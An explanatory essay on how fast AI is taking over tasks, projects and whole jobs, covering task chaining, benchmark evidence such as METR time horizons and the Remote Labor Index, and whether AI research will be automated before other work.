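In one example, a job has three tasks. The first takes a person 25 minutes, and the AI gets it right 95% of the time, but checking the AI's work takes as long as doing the task. The second takes a person 6 minutes, and the AI succeeds only 30% of the time. The third takes a person 8 minutes, and the AI succeeds 90% of the time, with a check that takes 4 minutes. If the firm considers each task separately, it leaves the first two to the person, and the job takes 35.4 minutes of the person's time on average. If the AI instead attempts all three in a row and the person checks only the final result, it takes an average of 3.9 attempts to get a correct one. At 4 minutes per check, that takes 15.6 minutes, so the firm saves time by giving the AI the second task even though it usually fails at it.

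This works only if the final check exposes earlier mistakes and failed attempts do no harm. A program with good tests meets both conditions, but the brand recommendations in the Boston Consulting Group experiment did not. The consultants who used AI there were wrong more often, even though they wrote more coherently.

Chains also make the order of tasks matter. Demirer and colleagues describe a workflow with two tasks that suit AI and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI, but if the same four tasks are rearranged so that the suitable ones are adjacent, AI takes over both. An earlier version of the paper compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the background research, slides and examples in one block before class, and could delegate the whole block. A tutor does similar tasks in between working out what the student has misunderstood, so Demirer and colleagues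 expect delegating them to help less.

As AI improves, the best arrangement changes abruptly. In another of the paper's examples, with one easy and one hard task, the firm uses no AI until an index of AI quality reaches 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI helps with the easy task. Above that, AI does both tasks as a chain.

Demirer and colleagues tested the theory by combining lists of tasks in American occupations with records of what people used Claude for. The tasks AI performed came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than chance would produce. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was four or five percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one next to it. Whether AI did the task two places away made no clear difference. The researchers also expected less use of AI where the suitable tasks were scattered. They found this in 525 business processes for which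 practitioners had documented the order of tasks, but could not detect it in 872 occupations for which a language model had supplied the order.

These are correlations, and the records count any use of AI, including help that a person then reworked. The correlations support the idea that neighbouring tasks matter, but the runs were so short that there was little chaining to observe. The records were published in 2025, so chains are probably longer now.

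### A late surge in whole jobs

Slow progress on tasks can produce fast progress on jobs. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks, and AI's ability to do each one is independent of its ability to do the others. If AI can do a share *p* of all tasks, it can do every task in a share *p*¹⁰ of jobs.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Share of ten-task jobs AI can do entirely |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
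| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If AI could do half of all tasks at the start and gained five percentage points a year, it would take six years to be able to fully automate 11% of jobs and only four more to automate the rest. The share of tasks it could do would rise steadily, but the share of jobs it could fully automate would stay low for years and then rise quickly. Real jobs vary in how many tasks they involve, which makes that rise more gradual. When AI can do 90% of tasks, it can fully automate 81% of two-task jobs but only 12% of twenty-task jobs.

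The independence assumption matters even more. Suppose again that AI can do 90% of tasks. If the missing tenth consists of one task in every job, AI cannot fully do any job, but if the missing tasks are concentrated in a tenth of jobs, it can fully do the other 90%. The share of tasks AI can do is therefore a poor guide to the share of jobs it can do, unless we also know how the missing tasks are distributed across jobs.

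The gaps often have common causes. The pace of automation depends on how many jobs share a weakness and how many weaknesses each job has. For example, AI might have five weaknesses, with developers fixing one each year. If each weakness blocks a different fifth of jobs, automation proceeds at a steady 20% a year. If one weakness blocks 80% of jobs by itself, most of the economy becomes automatable in the year developers fix it. In an intermediate case, every job runs into two of the five weaknesses, with all pairs equally common. The first fix then makes no jobs automatable, and the next four make 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of jobs automatable.

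Patel suggests that the weakness holding up most jobs is AI's inability to learn on the job, which would make the second case plausible. Mollick also lists memory among the possible next bottlenecks. He calls such a bottleneck a "reverse salient", a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the growth of electrical systems often stalled on a single problem. When AI companies solve such a problem, everything it was holding back can advance at once.

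Mollick's example is slide presentations. Models could already read a book and decide what belonged on each slide, but they had to build the slides with code, and the results were dull. In late 2025 Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro became good enough to draw each slide as a picture, and the same underlying intelligence suddenly produced attractive presentations in almost any style. This did not make consultants replaceable, because they also have to win people over and work out what a client needs but hasn't said. The One Useful Thing essay therefore predicts many lurches rather than one jump, each leaving some work for people. This resembles the case in which most jobs have more than one weakness and the largest lurches come last.

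### Redesigning the job

A firm can give the weak task to a person and the rest to AI, without waiting for AI to master every task. Coey points out that if dividing the work costs nothing, output in an O-ring process is found by taking the quality of the better performer on each task, human or AI, and multiplying these together. In the ten-task example, a person who does the tenth task correctly 97% of the time raises the overall success rate from 55% to 89%, slightly more than improving the AI to 95% on that task would. When work can be divided this way, jagged capabilities are no great obstacle, and the economic gains arrive well before the AI's worst skill reaches human level.

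Dividing work takes time, because someone has to explain to the next person what has happened so far. Demirer and colleagues include this hand-off cost in their theory and use it to explain why a professor wipes the board. Finding and instructing a cheaper worker in the middle of a lecture would cost more than the professor's minutes. AI lowers the skill a job requires, which makes broad jobs cheaper, but it can also make hand-offs quicker, which favours narrow jobs. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

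Firms will vary a great deal in how easily they can separate tasks. *AI Adoption and Systemwide Change*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, finds that relying on AI makes decisions more variable, which causes trouble when decisions in different parts of an organisation affect one another. A modular organisation, whose parts work independently, avoids this. The telephone company AT&T was not modular in this way. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), studies how AT&T replaced the operators who connected calls by hand. At first, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the technology improved or service areas grew. The study concludes that a single task can hold up automation if it interacts with many others.

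Some early evidence suggests that clients are regrouping tasks. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), Chin, Kala and colleagues at OpenAI and Upwork examined job postings on Upwork's freelance marketplace. Postings that involved AI included slightly more tasks than others, and more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI. Fixed-price budgets for the AI postings were about 52% higher than for other postings in the same line of work and month. The study does not show that clients regrouped tasks to get around something AI did badly. Freelance projects are also easier to rearrange than permanent jobs.

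If redesigning jobs is cheap, the late surge largely disappears, because firms automate part of each job as soon as they can and combine the remaining tasks into new jobs for people. If redesign is expensive, firms have more reason to wait until AI can do the whole job. Rigid organisations therefore lend some support to the sudden-jump argument, although its opponents usually cite them as a reason to expect delay.

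### What happens to the remaining human task

The last human task in a process can become more valuable as machines take over the rest. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) illustrates this with corn. Machines have made corn so cheap to grow that a pound of kernels costs about ten cents at the farm. But a pound of corn chips costs about four dollars, because people still do much of the transporting, processing and shelf-stacking. The money goes to the tasks that are still expensive. By this reasoning, workers should hope that AI is vastly better than they are at the tasks it takes over, because a machine that is only slightly better takes the job without making the product much cheaper.

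Gans and Goldfarb find a similar result within a single job. Labour income can rise under partial automation because the focus effect makes the worker's remaining tasks more productive. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, "exposure" indices, which count the tasks in an occupation that AI could affect, will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

But higher productivity does not guarantee that everyone keeps their job. Imas imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then become ten times as productive. Nine of the workers will lose their jobs if customers want no more calculators than before, but the firm will hire if a lower price attracts enough new buyers.

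The number of tasks in a job also affects how much a firm gains by automating one of them. Suppose it costs 10 million dollars to automate a task. A firm that spends this on one of twenty tasks still needs the worker for the other nineteen, but a firm that spends it on the only remaining task saves the entire wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure. A long-haul driver mostly drives, so automating driving could eliminate the job. A consultant has at least seven or eight tasks, and has more time for clients if AI takes over the data analysis.

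In a comment on Imas's essay, a reader drew a darker conclusion for consultants. A firm has little reason to invest in automating a twenty-task job until technology developed elsewhere can do nineteen of the tasks. The incentive is then at its strongest, because only one task is left to automate, and the job may disappear almost overnight. Until then, the people who do it may be earning more than ever, so they would not see the threat in their pay.

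## How fast AI is taking over tasks and projects

Workers who cannot see the threat of AI in their pay may see it in how often AI succeeds at their daily tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measures this success rate for thousands of office tasks to test which of two patterns AI progress follows. In a *crashing wave*, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing at a narrow group of tasks to nearly always succeeding, and then the same happens with another group. In a *rising tide*, AI gets somewhat better at almost everything at once. In MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens compares the two patterns to standing on a beach, where a wave suddenly knocks a few people over while a tide rises around everyone.

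### Sixty thousand ratings of office work

The MIT FutureTech researchers started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. GPT-4 identified 11,768 of the 18,786 tasks as ones where a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then turned each of these into short, realistic assignments that contained all the information needed. The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 AI models released between June 2023 and August 2025, with five models answering each assignment.

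People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, and the researchers did not tell them the answers came from AI. A 7 means a manager would barely accept the answer without edits. An 8 is as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 is better. By July 2026 the team had more than 60,000 ratings, covering 6,648 tasks. The median assignment would take a person 2.75 hours.

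Across all 41 models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. A score of 7 roughly meets the definition of task automation, since nobody has to redo the work. But an employer who can't tell which 60% are acceptable still has to pay someone to read every answer.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which relates the *log-odds* of success to the length of the task. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. They are 0 when AI succeeds half the time, about 1.5 when it succeeds 82% of the time and about −1.5 when it succeeds 18% of the time. For answers that scored at least 7, the result was

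log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes a person needs).

The slope is small, at 0.27. By this formula, AI succeeds at about 68% of ten-minute tasks and still at 55% of tasks that take a thousand minutes, or two working days.

Success rates also differed fairly little between kinds of work. Of 22 occupational groups, legal work had the lowest rate, at 49.8%, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69.0%. The study covers only the written part of a mechanic's job, which helps explain the high rate for repair work. The effect of task length varied more between groups. Longer tasks were clearly harder for AI in about half of them, most of all in personal care (a slope of 0.39) and in architecture and engineering (0.34). In healthcare and law, length made no detectable difference, although the legal result comes from only 600 ratings.

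The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose quickly, from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length, while larger models outperformed smaller ones mostly on short tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine the smaller tasks within them, which size alone would not provide.

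### Why the slope matters

Suppose AI's reach grows tenfold, meaning it does tasks of any given length as well as it used to do tasks a tenth as long. With a steep slope of 3, chosen for illustration, this would raise its success rate on a task from 18% to 82%. A worker who had just dismissed AI as useless for that task would now find it right most of the time. With the study's slope of 0.27, the same tenfold growth would raise the success rate from 50% to only 57%, and the worker might not notice.

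When AI's success rate falls only slightly as tasks get longer, measuring progress by task length can make ordinary gains look dramatic. In the MIT data, the length of task that AI could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. But doubling a task's length lowers AI's success rate by only about two percentage points, so a gain of about two points is enough to double the length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

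How steeply AI's success rate changes with task length does not determine how fast AI improves over time. If the log-odds of success rose by 3 in one year on tasks of every length, the curve would stay flat, but AI's success rate on a typical task could go from 18% to 82% in that year. The change looks gradual in this study because the log-odds rose by only about 0.36 a year, and at that rate the same increase takes about eight years. According to the sudden-jump argument, the rate will increase sharply once AI does AI research, but data on models from 2023 to 2025 cannot show whether it will.

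An average can also rise smoothly while individual tasks change abruptly. Suppose AI always completes 60 of 100 tasks of the same length and never completes the other 40. If it becomes able to do ten of those 40 over the next year, the average rises only from 60% to 70%, but the change is abrupt for the people who do those ten tasks. GPT-5's results on METR's software tasks were partly like this. The MIT regression describes averages over many tasks, so it cannot rule this pattern out. It is good evidence that governments and employers will get some warning, but weaker evidence that any particular worker will.

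Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, AI will complete most of these tasks acceptably 88 to 97% of the time by 2030, with the highest rates on the shortest tasks. For work better than an average employee's, they project 78 to 91%. They expect near-perfect success at average quality to take until about 2035, because a constant yearly gain in log-odds adds fewer percentage points as success approaches 100%. At the 2030 rates for acceptable work, a job that needs ten such tasks to all go right would succeed 28 to 74% of the time if failures were independent.

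The researchers regard this as an upper bound because companies may not be able to afford to keep multiplying their computing power, and improvements in hardware and algorithms may also slow down. People who expect AI to speed up AI research would call it a lower bound.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements suggest much more abrupt progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an AI system is predicted to succeed half the time. METR measures each task's length by averaging the times of the people who succeed at it, then fits a logistic curve to the AI system's results to find the 50% point.

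Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's time horizon at four minutes, and METR put GPT-5's at about two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements to newer models. By then, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). That is about four doublings from GPT-5 in 15 months.

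METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that they had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2024. It predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies had made fast gains by spending much more on reinforcement learning and could not keep increasing its share of their computing budgets for long. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not arrived by November. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year. The pace could increase if AI is already accelerating research at Anthropic, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes.

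The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. In every variation the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest.

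Long tasks are the hardest to measure. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, including 31 that took eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Timing a week-long task properly means paying several experts for a week each and losing the data from those who fail. The enlarged November collection includes tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but their lengths are also estimates. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is therefore less certain than GPT-5's of two hours and 17 minutes.

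Doublings of the time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Because 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI than 2-minute ones, Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If they are right, the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart exaggerates what AI gained while horizons were a few minutes long, but does not exaggerate more recent gains in the same way.

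### Why the two studies disagree

Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's original data with their own method and found a slope of 1.08, four times as steep as in their own data. With that slope, a tenfold increase in reach raises success from 50% to 75% instead of 57%. They tested several explanations for the difference. METR's collection includes some tasks that take only seconds, but the slope was still 0.99 without the shortest ones. Workers may have misjudged how long the MIT assignments take, which would flatten the curve, but their estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

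The nature of the tasks is a better explanation. In METR's longer tasks, each step depends on the one before, as in debugging a complex system where every repair exposes a new fault. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. The MIT assignments require written answers of at most 700 words. A report of that length may take an employee two days because she has to find the figures, ask colleagues and wait for replies. But the assignment already contains everything she would have found out, so the AI only has to do the writing and some of the thinking. The human time therefore includes a lot of work that the AI does not have to do, so we should not expect human time to predict the AI's success very well.

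AI's measured success also depends on how its work is scored. METR mostly uses automatic tests, which a program with one serious bug will fail, whereas a memo with one weak paragraph can still satisfy a manager. But people can also be stricter than tests. METR found that AI did substantially worse when people judged its software work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it, presumably because code can pass the tests and still be unfit to use. Reviewers can catch such defects only if they know what to look for.

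The MIT team kept only tasks that GPT-4 classified as ones a language model could help with, and only assignments that could be completed with text alone. This removes many of the tasks on which AI would do worst, which raises the average success rate. METR's collection is also narrow, consisting mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and time horizons vary a great deal between fields. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work.

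Time horizons also tell us little where the slope is flat. METR (2026) calculates the horizon at any success rate *p* as

*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls with length. For a system whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the slope works out at about 2 log-odds per tenfold length. With the MIT slope, the 50% horizon would be more than 100,000 times the 80% horizon. A minute at one success rate would correspond to about three months of continuous work at the other, and neither number would help an employer decide what to hand over.

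Companies have begun to publish results from real tasks in their own work, though still only in AI research. Agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such data with METR-style horizons for the same models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for work inside Google. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete the company's real tasks only if they took about 12 minutes or less.

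The exact ratios are unreliable because Naam had to infer the METR-style horizons from a general capability index, and some of the tasks inside the companies may have been impossible for anyone. Their direction, however, is consistent with METR's own warnings. A 12-minute horizon at 80% success and a 46% success rate at around three hours together imply a slope of very roughly 1.3. Success would then fall faster with task length on real research work than on the MIT assignments, but still gradually enough that an agent can be useful on tasks that take an afternoon long before it can be trusted to do 15-minute tasks unsupervised.

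### Complete pieces of work

Two other tests compare AI with professionals on finished products. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations. Each task is to produce something a professional would deliver, such as a spreadsheet, a legal brief or a set of slides. Experts in the occupation compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI launched the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 did so in 83%.

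The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on real freelance jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 kinds of work, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional labour, or about 25 hours each. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to return the finished product. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's is at least as good.

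The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about six times the best score nine months earlier.

Some of that rise came from a better setup. The three new models had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it either accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of 150 dollars per project instead of 50, because it costs more to run. An employer would still pay 150 dollars for work that was good enough, since that is a quarter of the average project's value.

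Fable 5's attempts at an engagement ring redesign, a bathroom renovation and an animated advertisement were all too poor for a client to accept. Its ring, redesigned around a different cut of stone, looked far better than earlier attempts but had crude prongs. For the bathroom, GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was misshapen and had no surface textures.

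Checking such work is difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. To spot the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, and current agents are bad at operating 3D software. Measuring automation with AI judges may therefore show a jump that has not happened.

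### Why projects lag behind tasks

| Test | What counts as success | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks of 1.5 hours, from Mertens and colleagues | A manager would accept it without edits | 60% (mid-2024) | 70% (late 2025) |
| GDPval | At least as good as a professional's version | Just under 50% (September 2025) | 83% (March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | At least as good as a professional's version | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

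The O-ring theory, in which one bad part spoils a project with many parts, probably explains part of why AI scores low on whole projects, but other causes must be important. If accumulating errors were the main problem, AI should do worse on longer projects, but on the Remote Labor Index its success stays level or rises slightly as the human time increases. AI fails at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, while it finishes some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours. Human time is an imperfect measure of the number of steps, so these results don't refute the O-ring explanation.

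The kind of work is probably one reason the results differ. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of architecture, animation, audio and 3D design, which require an agent to use specialised programs and see whether the result looks right. The MIT study excluded such work, and GDPval consists largely of ordinary office documents. The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index would presumably be much higher if its projects were mostly memos. The standards also differ. A barely adequate answer passes in the MIT study, whereas the Remote Labor Index requires an agent to match a professional whom a client chose and paid.

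The pace of automation depends partly on why AI fails at these projects. If small errors accumulate over many steps, AI needs to become more reliable at everything, which suggests steady progress. If the main problem is that AI is bad at using professional software, fixing that one weakness could quickly make many kinds of freelance work automatable. The flat relationship with project length makes the second explanation more plausible for this test.

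Even a perfect score on benchmarks such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would leave some of the job undone. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed these two and a third test and found that the tasks in all of them are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already worked out what the client wants, collected the files and written the brief. For a freelancer, this preparation can be a large part of the work, and it often persuades the client to come back.

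### Whether the gap is closing

Whether AI's performance on projects is catching up with its performance on tasks depends on how one measures the gap. Between the first and latest scores in the table, the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index grew from about 45 percentage points to 67. In relative terms it shrank, from a GDPval score about nineteen times the Remote Labor Index score to one about five times as high. Log-odds are a fairer measure for a test whose scores start near zero. By that measure, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by 2.0 in nine months, roughly seven times as fast as success on the MIT tasks had been rising.

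This is a reason to doubt that the MIT projection is an upper bound. The comparison is imperfect because the MIT researchers gave every model the same prompt and no tools, while the agents on the Remote Labor Index got better tools as well as better models. But employers would also use the best tools they can get, and a projection based on models without tools leaves out the gains from using them.

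Another rise of 2.0 in log-odds by April 2027 would take the best automation rate from 15.8% to 58%, and a third by January 2028 would take it to 91%. The same rise in log-odds would have added 13 percentage points the first time, 42 the second and 33 the third. Two scores from different test conditions are far too few for a forecast, and AI may already have completed the easiest projects. But the calculation shows that a very fast rise can soon follow a low automation rate, so we can infer little about 2028 from AI's failure on most freelance projects in 2026.

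Results from newer models are mixed. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The same model passed 42.6% of the 122 long professional tasks with checkable outcomes in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest pass rate, 45.9%, but its average score was 77.4%. Many of its failures were therefore probably close to passing, and a modest improvement could be enough to pass many of those tasks.

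Unpublished work inside a company is a harder test because nobody has cleaned it up for use in one. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index of general capability.

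## Whether AI research is automated before other work

The sudden-jump argument assumes that AI will take over AI research before most other work, though the models in Hong's test fell short at an organisation that studies AI. There are good reasons to expect this order, but most apply to particular research tasks and not to the whole job.

### Why AI companies might start with themselves

A computer can easily check many of the results that AI engineers produce. For example, it can measure whether code that trains a model runs faster than before. AI has become very good at such work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person years, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas.

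AI research is also already done in text and code. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, Paleka lists chores that take up much of a researcher's time, such as turning instructions into code, fixing minor faults in a running experiment, looking for bugs and noticing when data look odd. An AI company can generate thousands of practice problems for each chore, with a built-in reward. It can also record what its own researchers type and train a model to imitate them. It would first need a hospital's cooperation to do the same for nurses.

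The forum post *AI development as the first fully-automated job* suggests that AI development could be automated before other jobs, contrary to its author's initial intuition that it must be last because people need it to automate all the others. Current methods need large amounts of data from each field, and the people who have the data may stall to protect their jobs. AI developers know their own field best and accept the risk of automating themselves.

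Finally, an AI company benefits more from speed than most employers do. A bank that automates its accounts department spends less on accounting. When an AI company automates some of its research, it can make the next improvement sooner, including the next improvement to its own automation.

### Gradual for researchers, abrupt for everyone else

Because of these incentives, Paleka forecasts gradual automation for researchers and an abrupt change for teachers. Like Christiano, he reasons that companies make the easy improvements in the skills they work on, so any remaining delay in automating research reflects real difficulty. He expects a year or two in which public models do far worse than they could at tasks unrelated to AI research, because the best people are working on something else.

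Paleka thinks neglect matters more than it used to because of how AI training has changed. Until about 2019, developers trained each system for a specific task. Between 2019 and 2023, they trained models on text from all over the internet, and the models improved at almost everything without anyone intending it. Since then, companies have again chosen which skills to improve, using carefully selected data and practice environments. Paleka expects some further broad, unplanned gains, but smaller ones, because the skills that models still lack are more specialised and less related to one another.

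Paleka's prediction that other work would be neglected has held up only in part. He acknowledged that companies would also automate whatever earns money, and the quick gains on GDPval suggest that office work got a lot of attention. The low scores for animation and 3D design on the Remote Labor Index fit his prediction better. If he is right, the abrupt change will come mainly in work that is both far from AI research and not very lucrative to automate, which is a smaller part of the economy than "everything else".

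### Epoch AI's objection

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes that AI research will be automated before other work. Epoch AI reviewed the 14 tasks that O*NET lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning, which AI is good at, would be enough for only six of them, such as writing articles and grant applications. It would be enough for only one of the five most important tasks. The other four involve preparing tissue samples, following safety procedures and directing studies. Epoch AI then used GPT-4.5 to classify the tasks of 12 research occupations and found a similar pattern.

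To replace such a scientist, an AI would need *agency*, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps without supervision, and *long-context coherence*, the ability to keep track of a large project for months. It would also need to use ordinary software, coordinate with colleagues and often do physical work. Epoch AI argues that an AI with all these abilities could already do most routine jobs, so broad automation should come before fully automated research.

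AI researchers don't handle toxic materials as some medical scientists do, so most of the physical obstacles to automating medical science don't apply to AI research. The argument that AI research won't be automated before other work therefore has to rest on agency, coherence and coordination. AI may acquire these abilities in some fields before others. GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person a working week, but agents of the same year produced a misshapen bathroom that no client would accept. An AI might acquire enough agency for AI research, most of which happens in code, without being able to run a renovation project.

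Epoch AI also doubts the commercial motive for automating research first. It estimates that research and development has contributed only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and that employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Much of the benefit of research also goes to others besides the company that paid for it. Selling AI to do ordinary work should therefore be the bigger business. This is a good argument about where AI companies will find customers, but a weaker one about how they will use AI in-house, since a company that keeps its research methods secret can use them to overtake its rivals.

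If Epoch AI is right that AI will automate much other work before AI research, a sudden jump would affect fewer jobs. Suppose AI can already do 60% of office jobs by the time it can replace AI researchers. Even if the resulting systems mastered every other office job the next day, the jump would cover only 40% of office jobs. Workers would also have had plenty of warning, since Epoch AI expects several disruptive waves of automation, and a large shift in public opinion, before AI transforms science or economic growth. On this view, AI is not close to replacing researchers as long as it can't do most ordinary computer work.

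Change could still be sudden in two ways under Epoch AI's argument. First, research and office work might both depend on one missing ability, such as Patel's continual learning, and become automatable together once AI has it. Second, AI might greatly speed up research before it can replace a single researcher. Paleka expects this, and argues that tests of how well AI does research alone are a bad guide to how fast a company is accelerating, because people and AI can each do the parts they are good at. Step 2 of the sudden-jump argument could then begin before step 1 is complete.

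### What would happen if the people left

"AI research is automated" could describe either a company whose researchers have excellent AI assistants or a company with no human researchers. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) distinguishes the two by asking how much output would fall if all the people were suddenly removed. In every major industry so far, output would have fallen to zero. Tractors, for example, make farms vastly more productive, but they would sit idle without people.

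Cotra defines three milestones for AI in a field. It reaches *adequacy* when it can make some progress alone, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would speed up progress because they only hinder it, as they now do in computer chess. She had earlier called AI research fully automated if firing a leading company's entire technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%.

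A hypothetical company shows how these thresholds relate. Its people and AI together make 100 units of progress a month, and its people alone would make 50.

| Monthly progress without the people | Milestone reached |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 5 | Adequacy |
| 60 | Parity |
| 80 | Cotra's earlier definition of full automation |
| 105 | Supremacy |

The losses from removing people and from removing AI need not add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. We also can't tell whether the company has reached the milestone from the share of tasks that AI performs. Suppose AI does 95% of the tasks at this company, and people do the other 5%, which is deciding what to research. If AI can't do that at all, progress stops when the people leave, and the company has not even reached adequacy. If AI can do it badly, progress may only slow down. As in the O-ring theory, the result depends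 on how well AI does the necessary task it is worst at.

In April 2026 Cotra thought that a company staffed only by AI agents would probably get stuck within weeks, though she wouldn't have been shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy. She expected AI to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Her other three milestones apply the same thresholds to AI production, which includes chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. She expected these to come after the research milestones, so her forecast supports the order in step 1.

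No company is likely to test how it would fare without its staff, and most of the available evidence is about how much a company would lose without its AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), for example, reports that METR found Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. That finding gives no indication of how Anthropic would fare without its staff.

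### Writing the code

AI has advanced furthest in writing code. Claude wrote only a few percent of new code at Anthropic before February 2025, but more than 80% by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If an AI writes 300 lines where a person would have written 100, the amount of code triples but no more work gets done. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic suspects that even this was somewhat high.

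These figures also don't show who decided what the code should do. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* adds that human developers review this code. In October 2026, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research overall. At the time, about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. (A month later, the laboratory's chief called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).) The 75% and the 88% are compatible. If an engineer tells an AI what to change, rejects its first attempt and accepts its second, the AI has written all the code, but the change still needed the engineer. By this measure, only about 12% of code changes would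 count as task automation.

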